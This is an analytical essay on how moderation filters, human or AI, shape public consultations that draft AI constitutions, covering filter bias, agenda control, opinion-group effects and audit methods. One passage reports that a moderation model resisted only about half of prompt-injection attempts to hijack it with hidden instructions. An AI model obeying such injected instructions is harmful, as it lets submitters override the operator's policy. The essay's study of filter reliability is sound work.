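An organiser could evidently slant a filter by adding a short description to the prompt. Few would do so on purpose, and the researchers chose extreme personas to make the contrast visible. A milder role, such as "you moderate for a progressive charity", might have a smaller effect or none. The political test compared left-wing with right-wing personas, so it can't show how a deployed filter leans when nobody has assigned it a persona.

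### Whether ordinary filters take sides

There is much less evidence on that default leaning. The closest is the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which three models flagged the same comments slightly more often when they were attributed to a Republican than to a Democrat. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral's service gave praise of Republicans an average score above 0.1, but it did the same for praise of white-collar workers and blind people, so the result does little to suggest a partisan cause.

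Many studies have used questionnaires to measure the political opinions of language models, but a left-leaning result may not mean that the model would remove conservative statements. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left by default but moved right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the study's scale when told that the asker was a conservative Republican. A progressive asker moved the answers left by at most 0.017. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right. The study attributes this to the models adapting to their audience, since by default they tended to assume that the asker wanted a Democrat's answer.

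If so, part of the measured leaning reflects a guess about who is asking. A filter might make a similar guess if its prompt named the organisation running the consultation, but the study tested opinions, not moderation.

None of these studies compares how often an ordinary filter removes equally acceptable proposals from each camp. Until someone does that for the filter in question, no one has a good basis for calling it neutral or for saying that it censors conservatives.

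### When the operator writes the policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and run. According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the company trained them to apply a policy that the operator supplies in the prompt.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the online-safety organisation ROOST, recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six labelled borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending ambiguous cases to a person.

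An organiser who follows the guide has to decide beforehand which contentious statements are offensive, because the filter needs labelled examples. The human moderators in 2023 could start with just the word "offensive" and judge statements as they came in. An organiser who defines an offensive statement as one that insults people might label the proposal about illegal immigrants as safe, while one who defines it as a statement that denies equal treatment to a group might label the same proposal as a violation. Both could tell participants that they remove offensive statements, and the model could follow either organiser's instructions perfectly.

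The model often won't follow the policies perfectly. OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels under every policy. The larger model managed this for 46.3 per cent of texts and the smaller for 43.6 per cent, about as many as the much bigger GPT-5 (43.2 per cent). Accuracy on each policy may be much higher. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46 per cent would correspond to about 86 per cent accuracy on each, though the report doesn't state how many there were. According to the guide, adding policies reduces accuracy somewhat, so an organiser with half a dozen grounds for removal might do better to test each statement against one rule at a time. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

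The guide also suggests testing alternative definitions. An organiser could run two drafts of a policy over the same statements and see which ones each draft would remove. This is a good way to find out whether a definition is too broad. It also lets organisers keep changing the definition until it removes the statements they dislike, then publish the final wording as if it had come first.

*Case as Judge* proposes a system that makes each decision without a policy prompt. It counts the label of each sufficiently similar past case as a vote. The operator changes the policy by relabeling cases. The editorial decision is then in the collection of past cases, which participants would find harder to read than a page of rules.

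### Keeping an issue from the vote

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described this kind of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They criticised colleagues who measured power by studying who prevailed in actual decisions. They argued that people exercise power by winning votes, but also by confining public discussion to issues that don't threaten them. Researchers who study only the votes will miss this, because the threatening issue never comes to a vote. One of their examples is a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at a faculty meeting but then sits there in silence, so the minutes would show no conflict.

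Choosing a filter for a public consultation is an editorial choice because the filter decides which issues voters see. The voting data can't show how they would have judged the rest. The people who set up the filter may also have an interest in the outcome. A developer that helps write the criteria helps decide which demands on itself can get into the constitution, even if it acts in good faith. The filter's vendor also has some of this power. Lelkes, quoted by the Annenberg School for Communication, calls private technology companies "the de facto arbiters of what speech is permissible" online.

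Filtering out disagreement could also make participants seem to agree more than they do. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) argues that Polis produces "illusions of consensus" by treating votes on isolated statements as agreement. She cites a Dutch civic association that stopped using Polis after one experiment because it saw no substantive connection between the statements people supposedly agreed on. Her objection would apply even without a filter, but removing the most divisive statements beforehand would strengthen it.

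The evidence supports the agenda-control argument better for scope filters than for harm filters. Scope rules tend to exclude proposals that go against the developer's interests, so the developer benefits from them. The disagreements that Fasching and Lelkes found among harm filters look more haphazard. They could change which views reach voters, but they don't consistently serve one interest. The 2023 trial also let participants vote on a statement against DEI and several other disputed positions, which an organiser trying to avoid controversy would have removed.

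Polis keeps the text of rejected statements, so if the organiser publishes the data, outsiders can read what the public didn't get to vote on. But there is no record of the views of people who, like the professor, read a rule against offensive statements and decide not to submit anything.

### The case for an editor

Leaving a consultation unmoderated is also an editorial choice, because each participant sees only a few dozen statements. Without moderation, people with the most time, or with a program that submits statements for them, could fill those places with their own views and crowd out other people's. By Bachrach and Baratz's own reasoning, they would then have power over the agenda without being accountable to anyone. This is a convincing argument for removing spam and duplicates, but it does little to justify removing a statement for being offensive, since an offensive statement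 takes up no more room than a polite one.

Harm filters are meant to protect participants from abuse. Fasching and Lelkes cite research suggesting that toxic behaviour shuts down deliberation and discourages people from taking part. If attacks on a minority cause its members to leave, their proposals will be missing from the vote, as they would be if a moderator had removed them. A filter that misses abuse can therefore also exclude views, which critics overlook when they count only wrongful removals.

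It is harder to tell how serious the danger is on Polis. Connor points out that participants can only vote on one another's statements, which prevents the quarrels that make comment sections unpleasant. A demeaning statement could still appear on hundreds of screens. That is a reason to remove abuse, but not to remove the calmly worded proposal about illegal immigrants, which some participants would find upsetting and others would support.

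Defenders of moderation can also argue that published criteria make the editor's discretion accountable. Software strengthens this argument in one respect. If an organiser uses an open-weight model and publishes the policy prompt, the threshold and all submitted statements, anyone can rerun the filter to check the removals, or change one definition to see what difference it makes. Nobody can rerun a human moderator's past judgement in this way. OpenAI's guide also shows how to make the model name the rule that a text breaks, which would supply the reason missing from the Polis data. However, the model's stated reasoning needs checking, because OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

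Neumann and colleagues doubt that a written prompt is enough. The model's developer may have given it instructions that take priority over the operator's policy. Some moderators also prefer to keep their prompts secret, because they fear that people would find ways around them. That fear has some basis, since the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model withstood only 51 per cent of attempts in OpenAI's tests to hijack it with instructions hidden in a message. However, those tests used the model as a chatbot, and a Polis statement leaves little room for such tricks. Neumann and colleagues also argue that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, so it should only assist people who can, and those affected should be able to contest the result. Palla and colleagues add that organisations struggle to track changes to their prompts, which makes it hard to establish later which version was in use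 when a given statement was removed.

The comparison of the seven systems points to another weakness in published criteria, since the four general language models received the same prompt and still classified the same sentences differently. An organiser who announces that the filter removes "hateful or offensive" statements has disclosed only a few words of the policy prompt. Participants would also need to know the model and its version, the definitions and examples, the threshold, what happens to uncertain cases, and who reviews them.

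## What a removed statement could have changed in the constitution

A defender of strict moderation could still question whether removing a divisive statement changes the constitution. Under a consensus rule, it would lose the vote anyway, so removing it beforehand would only save time.

The 2023 trial's figures support much of this objection. With the cut-off for group-aware consensus at 0.723, two equally favourable groups each needed about 85 per cent agreement. If one group was unanimous, agreement in the other could be as low as 72 per cent. Huang and colleagues report opinion groups of 708 and 386 people. If all of them had voted on a statement, it would have needed at least about 82 per cent support overall to get in, so a proposal that split the public 60 to 40 would have been left out.

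The team's guesses about which seed statements would be controversial were good but not perfect. Only one of the eight it tagged as potentially controversial has a clear counterpart in the constitution, compared with ten of the other 13 by a rough count. The three untagged statements without a clear counterpart are about obeying the user, seeming to give professional advice and acting as if the AI had a human identity.

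Removing a statement early probably changes little in the finished document if the statement divides people and a vote decides what goes in, but neither condition is guaranteed.

### Statements that only look divisive

Before the vote, a moderator has to guess how people will react to a statement, and the guess can be wrong. Only one of the controversial seed statements, about conspiracy theories, has a counterpart in the constitution. That principle is worded differently and also covers misinformation and violence, so it probably came from a participant's statement rather than the seed. The organisers had expected people to disagree about conspiracy theories, yet both opinion groups accepted at least one version of the idea.

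Another principle favours the response most likely to "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter". This is surprising in a constitution that also bars the model from helping with unlawful acts. A cautious moderator could easily have read the statement as a demand to switch off the safeguards and rejected it. It reached the voters, and it needed at least 72 per cent support in each group to pass the cut-off.

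Americans may also overestimate how much they disagree about censoring hate speech. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2026) cites a study by Solomon and colleagues whose title states that partisans agree on which hate speech to censor "but do not know it". A moderator could make the same mistake and remove a statement to avoid a quarrel that would not have happened.

The trial offers only these few hints, and the eight seeds are a poor sample. The organisers wrote or chose them to cover a range of positions. Several were sharply worded, and a participant's statement on the same subject might have been milder. It is therefore unknown how many of the removed statements would have won. Because the team stopped at 95 ideas, each popular statement that the moderators wrongly removed was lost and also left a place at the bottom of the list for a less popular one.

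### How removals can change the opinion groups

Removing a statement can also affect the statements that remain. Polis forms its opinion groups from the votes, so if moderators remove most of the statements on one dispute, the software has little information about where people stand on it and may group them by their votes on other issues.

Suppose that 708 participants are relaxed about an AI discussing religion and 386 are wary of it. The statement "AI should answer questions about any faith openly" gets agreement from 95 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second. If the conversation includes plenty of other statements about religion, Polis finds these two groups, and the statement scores 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is too low for it to enter the constitution.

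Now suppose that a harm filter overreacts to the names of particular religions and removes most of those other statements. This one names no religion, so it survives. The remaining votes mainly separate people who want a chatty assistant from people who want a businesslike one, which has nothing to do with religion. Each new group then contains the same mix of relaxed and wary people as the whole, and agrees at the overall rate:

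$$\frac{0.95 \times 708 + 0.70 \times 386}{708 + 386} \approx 0.862 \qquad\qquad 0.862^2 \approx 0.743$$

The wary participants had enough votes as a group to keep a statement out of the constitution. The filter removed the other statements that had made them a group, so that statement now gets in, although nobody has changed their mind.

The new dividing line could still partly follow the old one. It would be enough for just 130 typical members of the larger group to join the 386.

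| Grouping | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Group-aware consensus | Result at 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original groups, 708 and 386 | 95% | 70% | 0.665 | Out |
| 130 people change groups, 578 and 516 | 95% | 76.3% | 0.725 | In |
| Unrelated dividing line | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.743 | In |

Conversely, a statement with even support across the original groups could lose after a removal if the new line between groups happens to separate its supporters from its opponents.

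This invented example leaves out that the cut-off in the trial depended on the ranking, so if regrouping had raised most scores, the cut-off would have risen too. Removing a single statement would also hardly change a map based on 275 statements. A filter that consistently rejects one subject is more dangerous than a moderator who makes scattered mistakes, because it removes the statements that would have revealed a group.

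The group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to 1,094, which is more than the 1,002 participants. Anthropic notes that its figure of the groups uses raw data from before the team removed invalid participants and comments, which may explain the difference.

### Disagreement among the survivors

Huang and colleagues report that the participants mostly agreed with one another. They measured this with a polarisation index. For a statement with $n_{\text{agree}}$ agree votes and $n_{\text{disagree}}$ disagree votes out of $n_{\text{total}}$, including passes,

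$$PI = 1 - \left|\frac{n_{\text{agree}}}{n_{\text{total}}} - \frac{n_{\text{disagree}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right|$$

The index is 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal and 0 when everyone votes the same way. A statement with 85 per cent agreement, 10 per cent disagreement and 5 per cent passes has an index of 0.25, which was also the median in the trial. Passes suggest indecision more than conflict, so the team also multiplied the index by the share of votes that were not passes. The median of this adjusted index was 0.23.

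These values are low, and the team concludes that public participation "could potentially transcend partisan divides". But the team calculated the index only for statements that passed moderation, so the median excludes those the moderators removed. If they had removed 100 distinct statements, all more divisive than any that passed, restoring them would raise the median to what is now about the 68th percentile.

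The true figure could equally be lower. Many of the removed statements were probably duplicates of popular ideas, and if participants had voted on ten more versions of "AI should be honest", the median would have fallen. Neither possibility is a reason to distrust the votes on the 275 statements, but the result applies only to those statements, not to everything participants wanted to say.

The index also ignores the opinion groups, which matters for the claim about partisan divides. If 30 per cent of people disagree with a statement and the rest agree, the index is 0.6, whether the opponents are scattered across the public or all belong to the smaller group. A low index can also mean that nearly everyone rejected the statement. Group-aware consensus is more informative on both points. In the trial, those scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64, so some statements that the moderators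 let through did very badly.

A divisive statement can inform developers even if it loses its vote. The team published the votes on the two seed statements about the common good and individual liberty, so a developer who has to settle that question alone at least knows that the public was split. If the moderators had removed the two statements, the constitution would have been the same, but the developer might have assumed that the public didn't care about the question.

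### Drafting without a consensus rule

The objection depends on the trial's use of a vote with a cut-off. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and letting its score determine how often it was used in training. A statement with a consensus of 0.4 would then have had some influence on the model, whereas in the trial it had none.

A drafting model, a language model that turns the surviving statements into principles, can depart even further from the vote. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that first has a language model rephrase individual reasons and statements of values as general principles, because many are too narrow to serve as rules. At this step, one person's statement can produce a candidate principle without anyone else's agreement, though the candidate may be dropped later.

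Suppose 40 people out of 1,000 want an AI to respect religious objections to assisted dying. With a cut-off of 0.723, their view will never become a principle unless most other people agree. A drafting model that reads every statement might write that the AI should mention such objections when a user asks about assisted dying, which would take nothing away from the other 960. But the model can't draw on the 40 statements if a filter has already rejected them as offensive or off-topic.

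Even removing duplicates, the least harmful kind of removal under a consensus rule, can affect the constitution. The drafting model may treat a view that appears 40 times as more important than one that appears once, and a filter that keeps one copy of each idea hides how many people submitted it. But leaving duplicates in would reward anyone who submits the same statement many times, so the organiser has to decide which mistake is worse.

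A drafting model may also ignore minority views that it receives, and no vote count would show that it had. Without the consensus rule, a minority could therefore influence the constitution but would not be guaranteed to.

### What removing toxic tweets does to a political debate

The examples so far involve mistakes by the filter or the moderator. Habibi and colleagues point out that moderation would distort a debate even if everyone agreed on what was toxic and the filter never erred. If people discuss some subjects more angrily than others, a filter that removes the anger also removes some of what they said about those subjects. Every removal follows the criteria, so this is not over-removal, but it still changes the material.

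To measure the effect, Habibi and colleagues used a representative sample of American Twitter users, which another team had created in 2015 by drawing random account numbers and keeping those located in the United States. They collected about 400 million tweets that 432,882 of these users had posted between 2014 and early 2022. They then trained a classifier on 10,000 hand-labelled tweets to recognise political ones, which it did with 90 per cent accuracy, and drew five million political tweets at random.

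They converted each tweet into an embedding of 768 numbers, which places tweets with similar meanings close together. They then gave every tweet a toxicity score from Perspective API, removed those above a threshold, and compared the cloud of points before and after. Their measure is the Bhattacharyya distance. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average positions before and after, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ are the matrices that describe how the points spread,

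$$D = \frac{1}{8}(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det \Sigma}{\sqrt{\det \Sigma_1 \,\det \Sigma_2}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2}{2}$$

The first term grows when removing tweets changes the average tweet, and the second grows when it changes the spread. If the removal changes neither, the distance is zero. Removing tweets at random left the distance at practically zero, so a smaller sample alone does not increase it.

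Removing toxic tweets changed the debate. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter removed only 3 per cent of the tweets, but the distance between the original and filtered debates was about the same as after deleting four of the 67 topics at random. (The paper's text gives the distance as 0.7, but its chart ends at 0.10, so the researchers probably meant 0.07.) Deleting four topics removed about 6 per cent of the tweets, so removing a toxic tweet changed the debate roughly twice as much as removing a tweet from a randomly chosen topic. The researchers also removed the same number of tweets from the outer edge of the cloud of tweets, which produces close to the largest distance possible. The toxicity filter produced about a fifth of that distance.

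About 96 per cent of the distance came from the change in spread. The average political tweet stayed much the same, but the range around it narrowed, which suggests that the filter mostly removed unusual tweets. Insults against politicians lost the largest share, but the filter also removed a large share of tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. The results hardly changed when the insults were left out, or when the analysis used other embedding models, two other toxicity classifiers, or samples of German and Italian tweets.

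The measure would register the removal of one side of a dispute, but not which side it was. Habibi and colleagues do not compare conservative with progressive tweets. Their list of affected topics shows that the filter removed more from arguments about race, but not which side made them.

### Separating the subject from the swearing

The distance may reflect only the missing swear words. An abusive tweet lies in a different place from a polite one on the same subject, so deleting it moves the cloud even if no opinion disappears.

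Habibi and colleagues tested whether toxic wording alone explained the distance. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite every tweet with a toxicity score above 0.5 in less toxic language, changing as little as possible. Replacing the tweets with these polite versions changed the cloud less than deleting them did, so some of the distance must come from what the tweets were about.

For the other test, they compared the embeddings of highly toxic tweets with those of the polite versions, found the ten directions in which the two differed most, and removed those directions from the whole space. A tweet and its polite version should then lie in nearly the same place. Removing the toxic tweets still produced a substantial distance, though somewhat smaller than before.

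In the first version of their paper, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) wrote that the results stayed "virtually identical" without the toxicity dimension and that toxic language did not cause the distortion. In the 2026 version, they claim only that toxic language is not the sole cause, which fits the evidence better.

Even that separation depends on how well the polite versions preserve the original opinions. If the language model dropped part of an opinion along with the abuse, the method counts the lost part as wording and underestimates how much content the filter removes. Ten directions may also be too few to capture every kind of rudeness, which would make the method overestimate the content removed.

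### Rephrasing in place of removal

The same experiment also tests rephrasing, a milder form of moderation that the trial's moderators had done by hand. Rephrasing reduced the average toxicity of the tweets from 0.71 to 0.26. The average similarity between a tweet and its new version was 0.97, where 1 means identical. Pairs of tweets in the data already have an average similarity of around 0.7, so a high score is weaker evidence of closeness than it appears.

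Rephrasing had only a small advantage over removal at strict definitions of toxicity, but the advantage grew as the threshold fell. Habibi and colleagues explain that the most toxic tweets often contain nothing but an insult, so there is little to preserve. Rephrasing also helped less on topics where toxic language was common and closely tied to the usual vocabulary. A constitution process would gain the most from rephrasing statements that make a real proposal in rude words.

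The published examples are less reassuring than the averages. One tweet accused the Prophet Muhammad of several crimes. The model rewrote it to say that he "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones", which removed the accusation and left almost no opinion. Another tweet suggested putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and some women together on an island. The model used politer names for the groups but kept the suggestion, so a demeaning idea could now pass a toxicity filter.

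Rephrasing might also change the vote. Habibi and colleagues trained a model to predict likes and retweets, and it predicted slightly more of both for the polite versions than the originals had received. If the same holds for votes on Polis, a rewritten statement could pass a cut-off that the original would have missed. That may be fair if rudeness had put voters off an idea they would otherwise support, but not if the new version says something else. The researchers warn that users may find such rewriting intrusive or manipulative.

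### From tweets to civic statements

These results don't carry over directly to a consultation on AI, where people probably write more politely. A filter that removes 3 per cent of political tweets might remove almost no consultation statements, and so could hardly distort anything. Most removals would then come from the rules about relevance and feasibility, and the Twitter study did not test rules of that kind.

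The second term of the measure's formula also requires more texts than the embedding has dimensions. The trial's 1,127 submitted statements would just be enough for 768 dimensions, but with the 275 that remained, $\det \Sigma_2$ is zero and the distance has no finite value. Anyone applying the method to the trial would have to compress the embeddings first.

Even then, a large distance would not show that the moderators had done anything wrong. It is calculated without judging which content is worth keeping, so removing hundreds of lines of gibberish would also count as distortion. A post deleted from Twitter is gone from the debate, but most statements in the trial would not have entered the constitution anyway, so distorting the pool of statements need not distort the list of principles.

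The underlying mechanism seems likely to carry over. If people who want an AI to speak bluntly about crime or race also tend to write bluntly, a harm filter will remove more of their proposals than of their opponents', even if it applies its rule correctly each time.

### Redrafting with the removed statements restored

The direct test would be to restore the removed statements, redraft the constitution and compare the two versions. Huang and colleagues did not do this and leave sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices to future work. Under the trial's rule, each restored statement would also need enough votes from both groups to be included.

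The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared only about half of their concepts, yet the models scored almost equally on tests of language understanding (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). They did not differ measurably in political leaning, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Since replacing about half of the ideas barely changed the general scores, restoring a single removed statement would probably not change them measurably.

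Removing a single statement could still have changed some of the model's answers. One of the public principles favours the response that is "least scary", and Anthropic's constitution contains nothing similar. When the team asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution began one about a girl alone in a house at night, and the model trained on the public constitution declined. Huang and colleagues attribute the refusal to the principle about scariness. A moderator could easily have rejected the statement behind it as too vague, and the public model might then have told the story. One pair of answers is weak evidence, though, and the public constitution's principle against condoning violence may also have contributed to the refusal.

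## How over-removal can be detected and corrected

To find out how many removals were wrong, an organiser has to re-examine the removed statements. Some ways of doing this are already in use outside constitution processes. The UK Parliament publishes rejected petitions, Meta audits a random sample of its removals, and EU law gives users of online platforms a right to appeal. Researchers have also tested an "unsure" label on Polis statements. Putting removed statements to a vote and drafting a constitution twice are only proposals. Nobody seems to have published results from any of these checks on a constitution process.

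### Publishing removals with reasons

The UK Parliament tells people why it has rejected their petition and usually publishes the rejected text, according to its *Standards for petitions*. Its guide *What if a constituent's e-petition has been rejected?* reports that it rejects around three quarters of online petitions, most often because they repeat one it has already published. Moderators in the 2023 trial removed almost the same share of statements, but outsiders can look up the reason for most of Parliament's rejections.

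Readers can also disagree with the reason given for a rejection. In UK Parliament's *Review Rules for UK Government Petitions*, a petitioner asked for the rules to be changed so that petitions about honours could appear when there was public demand for them. Parliament rejected the petition because it was "not clear" what it was asking for. A reader who compares the petition with that reason may well find the request clear enough. Published rejections also make research possible. *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* uses them to measure how the rejection rate changed over time.

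A Polis organiser could easily do the same. The Computational Democracy Project already recommends releasing the full data and telling participants beforehand. Moderators would only have to note a reason with each decision, which takes a few seconds. The organiser should also list the statements that were neither approved nor rejected. Based on Gelauff's counts, these make up about 17 per cent of participants' statements, and strict moderation hides them just as it hides rejected ones.

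Abusive or private content is an obstacle to publishing removed statements. Parliament doesn't publish rejected petitions that are defamatory, confidential, or "offensive or extreme". The last exception covers the contentious views that a harm filter is most likely to remove wrongly, so publication works best for the least disputed removals. An organiser could publish the rule applied and the date for each withheld statement, black out names, and let an outside auditor read the full text in confidence.

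### Auditing a random sample

Publishing a list of removed statements helps only if somebody reads it. In an audit, a computer picks a random sample of the removed statements, and reviewers who took no part in the moderation judge each one against the written criteria. They shouldn't see the original reason for removal, because it might influence them.

Suppose that reviewers find 12 legitimate statements in a sample of 100, drawn from 852 removals as in the 2023 trial. If 12 per cent of all the removals were wrong, that makes about 102 statements. Another random hundred might have contained eight or 17, so the estimate needs a range. With $\hat p$ for the share found, $n$ for the sample size and $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives

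$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} \;=\; 0.070 \text{ to } 0.198$$

That is roughly 60 to 169 statements. If 102 removals were wrongful, precision would be about 88 per cent. If all 275 accepted statements were also acceptable, the false positive rate would be 27 per cent.

At half a minute per statement, each reviewer needs 50 minutes to read the sample. A sample of the same size would be enough for 85,200 removals, because the width of the percentage range depends almost entirely on sample size. With only 852 removals, one person could read them all in about seven hours and avoid sampling error.

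A simple random sample can miss the most sensitive cases. If moderators had removed only 40 of the 852 statements as hateful or offensive, a sample of 100 would contain about five of them. An auditor would do better to read all 40 and sample the rest.

Reviewers should come from different opinion groups, because reading more statements doesn't resolve disagreements about what counts as a mistake. Suppose that one group considers 12 of the 100 statements legitimate, the other considers 20 legitimate, and nine statements are on both lists. The estimate is then 77 wrongful removals if both groups must agree and 196 if either group's judgement is enough. With reviewers from the first group alone, the organiser would report 102 without knowing how much the estimate depended on the choice of reviewers. People may also excuse statements they agree with, so each reviewer should name the rule that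 a statement breaks.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the same basic method. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), its staff label samples of the content it has acted on and calculate a 95 per cent range. Two people may review an item, with a third to break a tie. A tiebreaker suits a company that needs a single figure, but in a consultation it would hide the statements on which the groups disagree. The organiser should therefore publish both groups' counts.

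Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in 12 was wrong by the company's own standard. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content in a quarter. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of everything people posted. Meta also estimates the number of wrongful removals, a measure it explains in *False Positive Volume* (2025). The H1 2026 report describes the rate of mistakes as consistent but also says that false positives rose by more than 100 per cent. An organiser who published only a rate could miss such an increase.

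### Testing with paired statements

An audit estimates how many removals were wrong, but not whether the filter treats political camps alike. To test that, the organiser writes pairs of statements that match in tone, length and grammar but point in opposite political directions. One pair might be "AI should encourage people to support stricter gun laws" and the same sentence with "looser". The filter judges each statement separately, and the organiser compares the rejection rates. Here is an invented result for 200 pairs:

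| | Progressive version admitted | Progressive version removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative version admitted | 170 | 7 |
| Conservative version removed | 17 | 6 |

The filter removed 11.5 per cent of the conservative statements and 6.5 per cent of the progressive ones. Only the 24 pairs that it split say anything about a difference. If the filter had no leaning, each of those pairs would be equally likely to split either way, and the chance of a division at least as uneven as 17 to 7 would be

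$$2\sum_{k=17}^{24}\binom{24}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx 0.06$$

This is grounds for suspicion but not proof, so the organiser should test more pairs. Running the tests takes little effort, but writing good pairs is hard because the filter might be reacting to the word "looser" rather than to the politics. Wording each issue in several ways reduces that risk, as does having people from both camps check the tone.

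The method also works for scope filters. The pair "The AI should report illegal activity" and "The AI should never report illegal activity" would show whether a feasibility rule lets through only the prohibition.

Researchers have used similar substitutions to test how filters react to the names of groups and to a speaker's party, but apparently not to compare matched proposals for an AI constitution. Even a filter that passed such a test could remove more of one camp's real statements, because participants don't write in matched pairs. Human moderators are harder to test than software, because they may recognise the pairs and the organiser would have to remove the pairs from the queue before anyone could vote on them.

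### Sending doubtful cases to people

One proposal for catching some mistakes during moderation is to run two filters and have a person decide whenever they disagree. Suppose that each filter wrongly rejects 47 of 940 acceptable statements. If their mistakes are independent, they will both reject only about two and disagree on 89, which a person then reads. If they share half their mistakes, they disagree on only 46, but both reject 24 acceptable statements that nobody reads. A short list of disagreements may therefore mean that the filters make the same mistakes. Choosing filters from different developers might help, and so would having the reviewer read a random sample of the statements both filters rejected.

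Bhatia and Sukthankar tested a simpler way to find doubtful cases by giving Mixtral an "unsure" label. The model used the label for about 2 per cent of statements on average with the simplest instructions, and for 7 per cent when it had seven labels and was asked to extract the ideas and write out its reasoning. The researchers think this works better than asking a model about its confidence afterwards, but they measured only how often Mixtral chose the label, not whether it would otherwise have got those statements wrong.

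In Bowling Green, 1 per cent of the 896 statements would be about nine. The model also firmly rejected about 36 statements that the human moderators had accepted, and a reviewer who read only the nine would not have restored any of them. It would be safer to let the software accept statements but never reject one on its own. A person would then have read about 94 statements, including the unsure ones, which would take 47 minutes at half a minute each. A process a hundred times as large would take almost 80 hours, still far less than reading everything.

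### Whether reviewers overrule the machine

Human review corrects a filter only if the reviewers are willing to disagree with it. *Power Echoes* (2026), a paper on bias in moderation, cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too heavily on an algorithm's suggestions and came to give much the same verdicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this tendency, known as automation bias, from fields including aviation and medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. If a reviewer confirms 80 of a filter's 85 rejections, the count alone can't show whether the filter is accurate or the reviewer is deferring to it.

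One remedy is to have reviewers judge each statement before they see the filter's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software, summarises research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance on the machine. It also cites findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A reviewer can judge a 140-character statement in a few seconds, so a filter's explanation probably saves little effort and may just persuade the reviewer to agree.

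The organiser could therefore show reviewers the question and the statement, record their decision, and only then reveal whether the filter rejected the statement. But if the queue contains only rejected statements, reviewers will already know. Mixing in an equal number of admitted statements solves this but doubles the reading. The cited research is mostly about other kinds of work, so it is uncertain how much these precautions would help on Polis.

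### Letting voters see some of the removals

Polis data include some accidental evidence of how the public votes on removed statements. In some conversations, people could vote on a statement before it was removed, and the data still contain those votes. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from other participants with statements from the same conversations that had the same number of votes. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements. Participants mostly passed instead, with passes 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was 2.6 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

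That pattern is consistent with moderators mainly removing muddled or irrelevant statements rather than suppressing disputed opinions. But some of the 1,212 statements could have been popular despite the average. The comparison also leaves out everything that moderators removed before ten people had voted, probably including the worst abuse.

An organiser could test for over-removal after the main vote by recruiting volunteers who agree to see rejected statements. They would vote on a random sample of borderline removals, mixed with accepted statements and without labels. The sample would exclude statements containing threats or private information. To collect 50 votes from each of two opinion groups on 60 removed statements, the organiser would need 6,000 votes. That would take 300 volunteers, each voting on 20 removed statements as well as the accepted ones in the mix.

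Even then, results near the cut-off would be uncertain. If 43 of 50 people in each group agree, the group-aware consensus is 0.716 and the statement misses the trial's cut-off of 0.723. With 44 in each group, it scores 0.749 and passes. People who volunteer to read rejected statements may also be harder to offend than the average participant. The vote can show whether a removal mattered, but it can't show whether the removal was right, since a popular statement can still break the rules.

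Language models might predict such votes without anyone having to see the statements. According to Bhatia and Sukthankar, the 2023 paper on Polis by Small, Vendrov and colleagues listed vote prediction among the possible uses of language models, along with moderation, topic modelling, summaries and reports. The paper also raised concerns about hidden biases that models acquire from their training data. A model that misjudges what a minority thinks would be poor at detecting whether a filter had silenced that minority.

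### Drafting the constitution twice

An organiser can compare constitutions drafted with and without the removed statements. If the organiser uses a consensus rule, this requires votes on those statements, which the test with volunteers could supply. A model can draft from the text alone, without votes, but it may produce different principles each time it runs. The organiser should therefore make several drafts from each set of statements and have readers compare them without knowing which set each draft came from.

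Suppose a principle about respecting religious objections appears in eight of ten drafts written with the removed statements restored, and in one of ten written without them. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, but it could easily explain a difference of four drafts to two. Restoring only the statements removed as harmful, and then only those removed as out of scope, would show which rule had the effect.

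Drafting takes little compute, but comparing 20 constitutions by hand is slow, and training a model on each version would take far more compute. The comparison can also miss over-removal. If the drafting model leaves minority views out, the two sets of drafts will look alike even when the filter removed every statement from a minority.

### Notice and appeal

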